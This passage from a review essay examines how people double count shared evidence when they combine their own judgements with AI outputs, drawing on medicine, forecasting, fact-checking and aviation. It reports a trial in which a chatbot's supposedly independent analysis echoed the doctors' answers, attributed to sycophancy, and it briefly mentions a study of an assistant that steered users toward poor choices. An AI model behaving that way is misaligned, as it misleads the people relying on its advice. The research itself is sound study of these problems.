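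Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, got a less reassuring result in another health system, where clinicians could not see the scores. With the most widely used research definition of sepsis, the AUC stayed at 0.89 for predictions from before any order for cultures or antibiotics. This is a weak test, because this version of the definition sets the time of onset at the first culture or antibiotic. For predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75.

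Part of that fall may be due to a change in which patients remained in the comparison. A separate measure of precision, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common, went up at the same time. Wong and colleagues found almost no drop when they used lactate orders as the cut-off. The second version clearly depends less on clinicians' actions than the first, but the size of the difference seems to vary with the hospital and the method.

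The research definition of sepsis also depends on what clinicians do, because it counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if they order cultures and antibiotics. A model trained on that definition is partly learning to predict clinicians' actions, even if its inputs contain none of their orders. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the official onset, so a model could flag sepsis hours before that onset and still be later than the doctor.

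### A chatbot that had seen the doctor's answer

Clinicians can introduce their opinion much more directly with a chatbot, because they type it in. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of a customised GPT-4 with 70 American doctors. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, listing possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then choosing a final diagnosis and next steps.

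In one arm, 27 doctors gave the chatbot the case at the start and could use its analysis while they worked. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary reference tools, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, and then to compare the two.

Doctors scored 85% on average when the chatbot went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors in the chatbot-second arm had scored 75% before consulting it. The chatbot alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so the doctors did not outperform it. The trial had no separate group without AI, and some of the improvement in the chatbot-second arm could come from looking at the case again.

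The researchers then noticed in the transcripts that the "independent" analyses looked much like the doctors' answers. They took 29 cases from each arm and checked how often the chatbot's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases when the chatbot had not seen any doctor's answer and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 24% and 52% of cases, respectively.

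The check was small and unplanned, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 48%. The cases in the two samples matched, so a difference in difficulty does not explain it either. Everett and colleagues connect the jump to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

A complete match is much weaker evidence that the doctor is right if the chatbot has already seen the doctor's answers, and the doctor can't easily tell how much weaker. In both arms of the trial, more than 95% of the doctors agreed that seeing the chatbot's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. The chatbot did repeat what doctors had typed, but the trial did not check whether confidence rose most when this happened, so it does not show that the repetition made doctors more confident.

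### Independent readers can miss the same cases

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every set of mammograms. In the strict form of double reading, each records a verdict before seeing the other's, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. Recording the verdicts separately prevents the kind of echo that affected the chatbot. A rule also combines the two verdicts, so neither reader has to decide how much weight to give the other's agreement.

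Readers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of cancers. But if half of each reader's misses are cancers that dense tissue hides from everyone, they will both miss about 11%. Replacing one reader with an AI model helps only if the model finds some of the cancers that the remaining reader misses.

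The way to find out is to count which cases each reader finds. Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023), in *When performance is not enough*, did this for a different task, predicting severe infections in people with kidney transplants. Eight physicians and a model estimated each patient's risk over the next 90 days from the patient's record. Of 120 patients, 38 went on to have an infection:

| | Model predicted it | Model missed it |
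|---|---|---|
| Physician predicted it | 16 | 2 |
| Physician missed it | 11 | 9 |

The model found 16 of the 18 infections that the physicians predicted (89%), but only 11 of the 20 that they missed (55%). The model and the physicians missed nine of the same infections, compared with about six if their misses had been independent. The model therefore tended to fail on the same patients, as one would expect if some records contained no warning signs. The 11 infections that only the model found are still a substantial gain.

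These counts are only a rough guide. They imply the model found 71% of the infections, but the same paper gives 58% for what appears to be the same cut-off. They also leave out the 82 patients who had no infection, so they don't include the shared false alarms that make agreement weak evidence.

The model was not given the physicians' predictions, but its output may have reflected earlier doctors' concerns. Roller and colleagues noticed that the number of laboratory values in a record seemed to predict trouble well, probably because doctors order more tests when something looks wrong. The physicians in the study could see those tests too. Keeping two assessments separate does not remove this kind of overlap when both are based on a record that other clinicians filled in.

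The physicians did not benefit from the model's extra detections. Their AUC was 0.63 without its predictions and 0.62 with them, while the model alone reached 0.72. When they saw the predictions, they predicted fewer of the infections (37% instead of 45%) and raised fewer false alarms. Junior physicians seemed to improve and senior ones to get worse, but this could easily be chance, because each group had only four physicians and they read different patients with and without the model.

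Roller and colleagues suggest using the model as a double check. Physicians would form their own view first, and an alarm would sound only if the model detected a risk they had missed. They would then see the model's output mainly when it differed from their view, so they would no longer get explicit reassurance from a match. They might still learn to treat the absence of an alarm as agreement, and so count the same data twice.

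## Forecasting, fact-checking and question answering

While a radiologist and an AI model usually read the same image, a forecaster and a model share more general information, such as the day's news, the base rate (how often similar events have happened before) and the price on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. AI forecasting systems read the news and interpret data much as human forecasters do, but faster and more widely, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of the information they use is new to most people, such as the specialised, paywalled datasets that Mantic, a British startup, gives its system.

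The person's own view may also come partly from AI. Top human forecasters already use it to find information, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). If a forecaster asks a chatbot for background, forms an opinion and then asks the same chatbot for a probability, that probability will be based on much of the same evidence as the opinion.

### Adding the same promotion twice

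Companies had a version of this problem long before language models. Demand planners, who predict how much of a product a company will sell, usually start from a statistical forecast and adjust it for things it leaves out. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 crates of lemonade a week, and a promotion adds 50. If the model doesn't account for promotions, it forecasts 100 and the planner should add 50. If the model already includes the promotion, it forecasts 150, and a planner who still adds 50 will order 50 crates too many.

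Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023), in *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, studied how people make these adjustments when they also have notes about the coming period, some useful and some not. When the statistical forecast came from a model that included promotions, people tended to misinterpret the information and adjust too much, which made the forecasts less accurate. They also relied on the current forecast and the sales increase from the last promotion, and ignored other information about earlier promotions. The lemonade planner made the same mistake by adding the last increase to a forecast that already included one.

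Double counting is a plausible explanation, though the result doesn't prove it. People could also adjust too much because they take a worthless note seriously, but that should happen with any statistical forecast, and the effect of the notes depended on which kind people saw.

In large companies, a forecast may pass through several departments. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence warn that more than one of them may adjust it for the same reason. They call this double counting, but they did not test whether it happens. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes a case study of a pharmaceutical company in which the benefits of adjusting forecasts were slight and often negative. Double counting could have contributed, but so could optimism about sales.

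### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Language models let forecasters hold a conversation instead of adjusting a single figure. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, 991 people from an online panel forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar-rouble exchange rate, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network.

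Every participant had access to a chatbot and had to use it at least once. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. For one group, the researchers told it to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. For the other, they made it a deliberately poor assistant by telling it to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

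| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, deliberately poor | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Bitcoin question explains much of why the poor assistant unexpectedly helped as much as the good one. On that question, people with the good assistant did slightly worse than the control group, while people with the poor one did much better. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

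Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, and dropping one of six questions is a large change. They also departed from their plan for handling extreme answers, because such answers made the groups differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. It is fairly safe to conclude that GPT-4 Turbo helped, but not that the quality of its instructions mattered.

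When the researchers asked the poor assistant for forecasts directly, it overestimated the number of migrants nearly sixfold and the number of commercial flights by 46%. Yet its users had the smallest errors of any group on the flights question. They evidently got something from the conversations besides the assistant's forecast, perhaps a sense of the right order of magnitude.

The experiment shows little about double counting, partly because people who know nothing about Bitcoin's computing power have hardly any evidence to count twice. Participants also did not give a forecast before consulting the assistant, so nobody knows what they already believed or how much their views changed. They gave a single number without saying how confident they were. Their improvement shows only that the new information helped their forecasts more than any misuse of it hurt them.

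### Better models, more shared reading

GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in the experiment and its training data ended in April 2023, so a participant who looked up the current exchange rate had information the model lacked. AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led the best model on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

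In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024. Live contests avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, in September 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. They had led by 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

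A forecaster who consults an AI system today is probably consulting one that has read the same articles. Suppose the forecaster reads three articles and settles on 70%, and a system that has read those three and fifty more also gives 70%. If the system has interpreted the articles at least as well as the forecaster, the forecaster's view adds nothing, and the right answer is still 70%. Treating the two estimates as independent, starting from even odds, would give 84%.

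### When a whole crowd asks the same model

The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because their separate errors partly cancel. If the forecasters have all consulted the same model, its error remains in the average.

Suppose ten people and a model each estimate next month's sales. Their errors are independent, and each estimate has an expected squared error of 1. Each person sensibly averages their own estimate with the model's, and then a manager averages the ten results.

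| Forecast | Weight on the model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0% | 1.00 |
| One person with the model | 50% | 0.50 |
| Average of ten people alone | 0% | 0.10 |
| Average of ten people with the model | 50% | 0.275 |
| All eleven estimates weighted equally | 9% | 0.09 |

Using the model halves each person's expected squared error but nearly triples the crowd's. Each person gave the model half the weight, which was right for someone acting alone. The manager's mistake is to treat the ten assisted forecasts as separate opinions when the model makes up half of every one. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the crowd's expected squared error never falls below 0.25, however large the crowd.

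*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a correction for this. The manager records each person's forecast before and after they see the model's, then moves the average assisted forecast towards or away from the average initial one. If the ten people average 400 units at first and 500 after seeing the model's forecast of 600, the best combination is about 418, so the manager should go 82% of the way back to 400. If people had almost ignored the model, the manager would move the assisted average further from the initial one. In the paper's three laboratory experiments, this method was at least as accurate as the assisted crowd, the unassisted crowd and the AI alone, and in many cases more accurate.

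Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether their assistants made the crowd's combined forecast worse by making people's answers more alike, and found no consistent evidence that they did. This is only mildly reassuring, because their participants started out knowing little about most of the questions and so may not have had much independent knowledge for the assistants to displace.

### Three models, much the same mistakes

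A forecaster might try to get a more independent opinion by asking a second model from a different company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Earlier research puts the correlation between people's errors in a crowd at roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

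By the formula for equally precise sources, a correlation of 0.77 means that three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, but the correlation probably exaggerates how much the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so an outcome that surprises every forecaster gives all their errors the same sign. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they have no evidence in common.

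To test conditional independence, one would instead take only the events that happened and check whether the models' forecasts still rise and fall together, then do the same for the events that did not happen. The models did share at least one fault, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They are now old, and newer systems with different search tools may differ more from each other.

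Wilson's results are consistent with shared errors. A team of all 274 AI systems in the contest trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while a team of the top ten was almost level with them. If the systems' errors had been independent, many of them would have cancelled out in the larger team. However, the larger team contained many weaker systems, which could explain the gap even if the errors were uncorrelated.

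Spiro also looked for signs that the models' mistakes had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but mostly because both were closer to the truth. The remaining shift was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. It also compares forecasts from late 2022 with those from early 2023, when few people had had much time to adopt the new tools.

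### A market price that returns as advice

The overlap is easiest to see when a model receives a forecast as part of its input. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and in the main contest the prompt includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) asked how much information AI systems add to that price.

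ForecastBench ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. On its index, always answering 50% scores 50, and higher scores are better. The baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Almost all of the models' advantage over always answering 50% therefore came from the price, and their changes to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

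More elaborate systems do only slightly better. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest.

Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds, sees a market price of 70% and adopts it. They then ask an AI system, which has also seen the price and answers 70%. The correct probability is still about 70%, because the system's answer mostly repeats the price. A forecaster who counts the answer as independent evidence will raise their estimate to 84%.

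Such an answer is useful only where it differs from the market price, and only if the system's changes tend to improve on that price. To find that difference, the forecaster has to know which price the system saw. Dominus warns that this is hard to tell from the forecast alone. A system whose answer is close to the market price may have used the price in its prompt or looked up a newer one, and outside entrants do not publish their prompts.

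Human experts can also repeat the market price. The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw it too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. If the market, a superforecaster and an AI system all give estimates close to 36%, they amount to much less than three independent opinions.

### Low overlap in question answering

The amount of overlap has so far been inferred, but Kong and colleagues estimated it directly from ChatBench, a dataset of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

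The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time. Workers using Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama alone.

The estimated overlap, λ, was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. Like the family doctors and the cancer calculator, the worker and the model can draw on very different knowledge to answer the same question.

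Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of its ideal weight. By their formula for people who ignore overlap, any model would help someone who trusted it this little as long as λ was at most 0.86, and the measured values are far below that. Too little trust was a much bigger problem here than double counting.

The weight may look lower than it was. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got a question right over as many as 50 attempts, but each worker saw only one response and couldn't know, for example, that the model would have given the same answer 49 times out of 50. Workers could also read the model's reasoning, which the measure doesn't include.

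A further test by Kong and colleagues suggests that this reading mattered. They built a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the question. For GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70%, and the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. For Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could apparently tell from a response when the weaker model was wrong.

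The data are also inconsistent with complete neglect of the overlap. When Kong and colleagues fixed awareness at zero, the remaining error in their fit grew 141-fold. A ratio like this can be huge simply because the unrestricted version fits almost perfectly, and it doesn't measure how aware the workers were. The estimate of awareness is too imprecise to show where they fell between slight and full awareness.

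The low overlap explains why. If the worker and the model are equally capable and the overlap λ is 0.1, someone who fully allows for the overlap gives each reading a weight of 0.91, while someone who ignores it gives each a weight of 1. That difference is hard to detect in people's answers. If λ were 0.9, the correct weight for each reading would be 0.53, and the two kinds of people would be easy to tell apart.

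### Fact-checkers who trust themselves too much

In fact-checking, the person can look for evidence the model doesn't have. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge statements drawn from Wikipedia. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. GPT-4o had no web access, and the researchers had adjusted its probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

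In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and classified 73.5% of them correctly. They would have scored 73.3% by always following the AI, but people and the AI were right about different statements. When the AI was 50% confident, people got 62% right. When it was confident, they would have done better to follow it.

People could underuse the AI in this way because they think too little of its evidence or too much of their own. To separate these explanations, the researchers had to know how strong people's own evidence was, but nobody judged the same statement both with and without the AI.

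They got around this with a second stage, in which 2,000 new participants judged statements under several conditions. In one condition, people saw the AI's probability for each statement. In another, they saw only that about 65% of all the statements were true, so differences between their answers reflected their own evidence. The researchers then converted each answer into the share of statements given that answer that were true. For example, if 80% of the statements people rated 95% likely to be true were in fact true, the researchers counted their evidence as 80%.

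They then assumed that people who put similar effort into similar statements found evidence of similar quality in both conditions, which let them match answers by rank. Among people who saw an AI probability of 40%, for example, those with the strongest tenth of the evidence should have given the highest tenth of the answers. The matching shows how much people's answers move with their own evidence and how much with the AI's.

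People responded to the AI's evidence almost as much as they should have, but far too strongly to their own. Combining the two perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their response to the AI by 0.1. The raw answers also show overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false were true.

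In an equation like the one from the radiology study, the fact-checkers' weights were 1.6 on their own evidence and 0.8 on the AI's. Suppose someone starts from even odds, finds evidence that makes a statement 80% likely to be true, and sees an AI estimate of 20%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel and the answer should be 50%. The fact-checkers' weights give 75%. The radiologists, who gave their own view nearly full weight and the model's about a quarter, would reach 70%, so quite different errors can produce nearly the same answer.

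The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. It assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that the AI's figure affects what people find only by changing how much effort they make. But participants saw the figure before they searched. Someone who saw 80% might have stopped at the first page that seemed to agree, then counted both the page and the AI's figure. The method could easily miss this kind of double counting.

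Otherwise there was little overlap for people to neglect. The AI's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of people who had not seen them among false statements, and 0.13 among true ones. Allowing for this dependence changed the correct answers very little. The experiment is therefore good evidence of overconfidence, but weak evidence about whether people notice shared evidence.

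### Why the results differ from radiology's

The three settings differ in several ways that affect double counting.

| | Chest X-rays | ChatBench | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Professional radiologists | Online workers | Online participants |
| Main source of their own view | The same X-ray | Their own knowledge | Their own knowledge and web searches |
| When they saw the AI's output | With the X-ray or after a first reading | After answering | Before searching |
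| Dependence between the two | Present, but λ not estimated | λ of 0.07 to 0.13 | Correlations of 0.13 to 0.20, given the truth |

The most important difference is probably in the second row. A radiologist without the clinical history has only the image, so a misleading shadow can easily lead both the radiologist and the model to the same error. A fact-checker who finds the right web page has evidence that an offline model can only partly reproduce, and there is no particular reason for the two to make the same mistake. Even if people neglected overlap to the same degree in all three settings, it would do noticeable harm only in the first.

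Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest another explanation for the different weights. Professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. The ChatBench results don't fully fit this explanation, because the workers were also amateurs but seemed to give the AI only about a quarter of its proper weight. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. The low estimate could also be due to the coarse measure of the AI's evidence.

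The methods differ as well. The main radiology estimate took each radiologist's stated probability as their own view, so any overconfidence was already in that figure and could not appear as a weight above 1. The fact-checking study corrected for overconfidence before estimating the weights. The nearest equivalent in radiology is the check that converted the radiologists' probabilities into actual frequencies. In that check, the radiologists' weight on the AI was 0.60, against 0.8 in the fact-checking study. The gap was much larger for the weight people gave their own view, which was 0.64 in radiology and 1.6 in fact-checking. But the equation fitted the radiologists' answers badly in that check, so the comparison is rough.

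The low overlap in fact-checking may also be specific to older tools. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky later gave a sample of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, and it classified 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o in the experiment. To forecast how people would perform with the new model, they assume that people respond to a given probability as they did before. But a person and a model that both search the web may well open the same page and misread the same ambiguous sentence, which would make the model's agreement weaker evidence than it was in 2024.

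## Interfaces that make people reason forward from the data

Decision-support software usually reads the data and presents an answer for the user to accept or reject. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, call this backward reasoning, because the user starts from the answer and tries to work out how the data led to it. In forward reasoning, the user works from the data to a conclusion with the software's help.

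When a system gives a finished answer, the system and the user each make the decision from the same data. The user can then count that data twice, but Zhang, Liu and Hußmann were worried about a different problem. People are poor at supervising a system that is usually right, so they miss its occasional errors.

Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. One of the existing tools it lists guides pathologists to the parts of a very large tissue image that may contain a tumour, and leaves the diagnosis to them. Its designers tuned it to miss as few tumours as possible, and a false alarm only gives the pathologist an extra spot to check. The pathologist gets no second diagnosis to add to their own, but knows that the software picked the spot for a reason and could still count that as evidence on top of the suspicious cells themselves.

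### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested forward reasoning with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. In a flight simulator, each pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger with a heart attack and a closed destination airport, and had to choose where to divert. Each had a table of nearby airports showing runways, weather, flying time and fuel. The pilots were split into four groups of eight, and each group used a version of the software that added a different kind of help.

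In the third scenario, the software made a plausible but flawed recommendation. Hamburg airport had closed, and the software recommended Hanover without accounting for traffic, though the other planes bound for Hamburg would want to land there too. The pilots knew that the software considered only what was in the table.

| Version | What the software provided | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
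|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The table, once the emergency began | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | The table with highlighted problems and up to three recommended airports, once the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | The table with highlighted problems, from normal flight onwards | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Continuous support, then recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendations version differed significantly from the baseline, and the groups were so small that the true figure for the sixfold increase could be anywhere from no increase to a factor of 39. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. Continuous support also influenced pilots' choices by marking slightly wet runways in red, which put some of them off Berlin even though they considered the wetness harmless.

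Recommendations alone did not lead to faster decisions than continuous support. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots who had both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who had only recommendations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them had already picked Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent case. When the software recommended it too, they felt confirmed and stopped checking.

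Zhang and colleagues count this confirmation as a benefit, and under time pressure it probably is one. But the pilot and the software had read the same table, so a matching recommendation is not evidence about anything the table leaves out. It only makes it less likely that the pilot has misread a number or overlooked a nearer airport.

A few pilots edited the software's criteria when it didn't recommend the airport they favoured. Those who got it to recommend their choice took this as confirmation, although they had produced the agreement themselves. The study recorded choices and decision times but not confidence, so it can't show how much more confident this made them.

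*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes a follow-up with language models in which people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked users to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on them. People who wrote a plan had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred, partly because the recommendations offered fresher ideas.

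An assistant that comments on the user's plan encourages forward reasoning, but it has to read the plan first. In the trial with doctors, the chatbot's "independent" analysis overlapped far more with the doctor's answers when the chatbot had already read them. If an assistant endorses part of a plan it has just read, the endorsement is weak evidence that the plan is good.

### Recording a judgement first

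Designers can encourage forward reasoning in several ways, which differ in how they handle shared evidence. The clinician with the rare-disease X-ray is a good test case. After flagging the X-ray, the clinician should put the probability of disease at 6.5%. If the model's evidence partly overlaps with the clinician's, the model's flag should raise this to 11%. A clinician who treats the flag as independent evidence would raise it to 83%.

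In the simplest design, the clinician has to enter their own estimate, 6.5%, before the model's output appears. Once the flag appears, the clinician still has to decide how far to change that estimate. The correct answer is still 11%, and the mistaken multiplication still gives 83%.

Recording a judgement before seeing the model's does prevent copying. The benefit is easiest to see with the bedside clinician, whose evidence is separate from the model's. When this clinician judges first, two flags justify an 83% probability that the patient is sick. Suppose instead that the clinician sees the model's flag first and goes along with it in half the cases they would otherwise not have flagged. Among 100,000 patients, both now flag about 60 sick patients and 505 healthy ones. The probability after two flags is then only 10.5%, because the clinician's flag is partly a copy of the model's.

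Two readings can depend on each other because the model influenced the person, or because both responded to the same shadow. Having the person judge before seeing the model's reading prevents the first kind of dependence but not the second, so it can keep the readings independent only if they are based on separate evidence.

Judging before seeing the AI's output might even make double counting more tempting. Clinicians who do so can truthfully say they reached their view on their own, so the model's agreement may feel like a proper second opinion. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) showed ophthalmologists a design that hid the AI's output at first. One ophthalmologist said that "the bias has been removed" and that she could then compare her conclusion with the AI's.

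One of the pilots similarly argued that captains should withhold their opinion until the first officer has spoken, so that there is some redundancy. This is a good way to keep the captain from influencing the first officer, but if both have read the same out-of-date weather report, they will still make the same mistake.

The chest X-ray experiment suggests that judging first doesn't reliably prevent neglect, since 35 of the 68 radiologists included in the estimates of neglect had read every X-ray before seeing the model's prediction. The estimates pool these 35 with radiologists who followed a different procedure, so they don't show whether judging first reduced or increased neglect.

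Bach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less useful, and they took no longer. Giving the AI less weight may have limited any double counting, but it doesn't show that the radiologists had noticed that they and the AI were using the same data.

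### Delaying or hiding the prediction

A gentler design delays the model's flag or shows it only on request. This gives the clinician time to form a view but doesn't require one. Once the flag appears, the clinician faces the same choice between 11% and 83%.

A clinician who never asks for the flag keeps an estimate of 6.5% and can't double count. When the overlap is heavy, the clinician loses little by not asking, missing a rise to 11% if the model flags the patient or a fall to 1.4% if it doesn't. For the bedside clinician, the loss would be serious.

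Forms of cognitive forcing include requiring a first judgement, imposing a wait and hiding the output until someone asks for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these in an online experiment with 199 participants. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately, and others only after one of the forcing steps.

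| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people followed a wrong suggestion about the ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% without it, but they did no better overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, so some people with forcing must have rejected good advice too. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they liked forcing less than others did.

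Following a wrong suggestion is automation bias. Participants did not report how sure they were, so someone who picked the rice, saw the AI pick it too and became far too confident would have counted as correct. The experiment is good evidence that forcing reduces blind agreement, but it provides almost no evidence about double counting.

Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an assistant that steered them towards poor choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. The groups were small, so this doesn't prove that the extra step did harm, but there is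 no sign that it helped. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

Cognitive forcing also has a poor record among doctors working without AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors written cases designed to trigger biases, some of them with a debiasing exercise. According to PSNet's 2019 summary of the trial, the exercise did not improve diagnostic accuracy, though the doctors believed it worked. That belief is a little worrying, because doctors who think an exercise has removed their bias have a reason to be more confident.

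### Evidence without a recommendation

Some tools leave out the recommendation and show evidence for and against each hypothesis the user wants to consider. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this approach under the name "evaluative AI". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer that shows which features of an image support or count against each diagnosis. The tool gives each feature a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

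Suppose the model responds to both the shadow the clinician has already seen on the X-ray and a faint thickening they have missed. A bare flag combines the two findings. A list shows them separately, so the clinician can cross off the shadow and count only the thickening. If the thickening has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, their estimate becomes 11%.

In the model with a pool of cues, much of the loss arose because the person could not subtract their own cues from the AI's average. A list of evidence could make that subtraction possible, but the clinician still has to do it. A clinician who has already seen the shadow and reads "shadow: supports disease" as a further reason to suspect disease counts the shadow twice, just as they would with a flag. A long list offers more chances to make this mistake.

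The experiments on this design measured accuracy and reliance on the AI, not whether people took its reading of the data as independent evidence. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it gave evidence for and against hypotheses than when it gave recommendations. They also ignored it slightly more often when it could have helped.

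*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no such gain in accuracy but did find a difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. The researchers showed 290 UK participants sets of 16 words, with some words chosen to mislead, and asked whether a given theme was present. They generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 and set its accuracy at 70%. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

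Their main measure was how much evidence people needed before saying yes. It uses the hit rate H (how often people accept a theme that is there) and the false-alarm rate F (how often they accept one that isn't):

c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

Z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A high c means someone is reluctant to say yes. Without AI, c was about 1.16.

| Design | Change in c compared with no AI |
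|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence only | −0.09 (not significant) |

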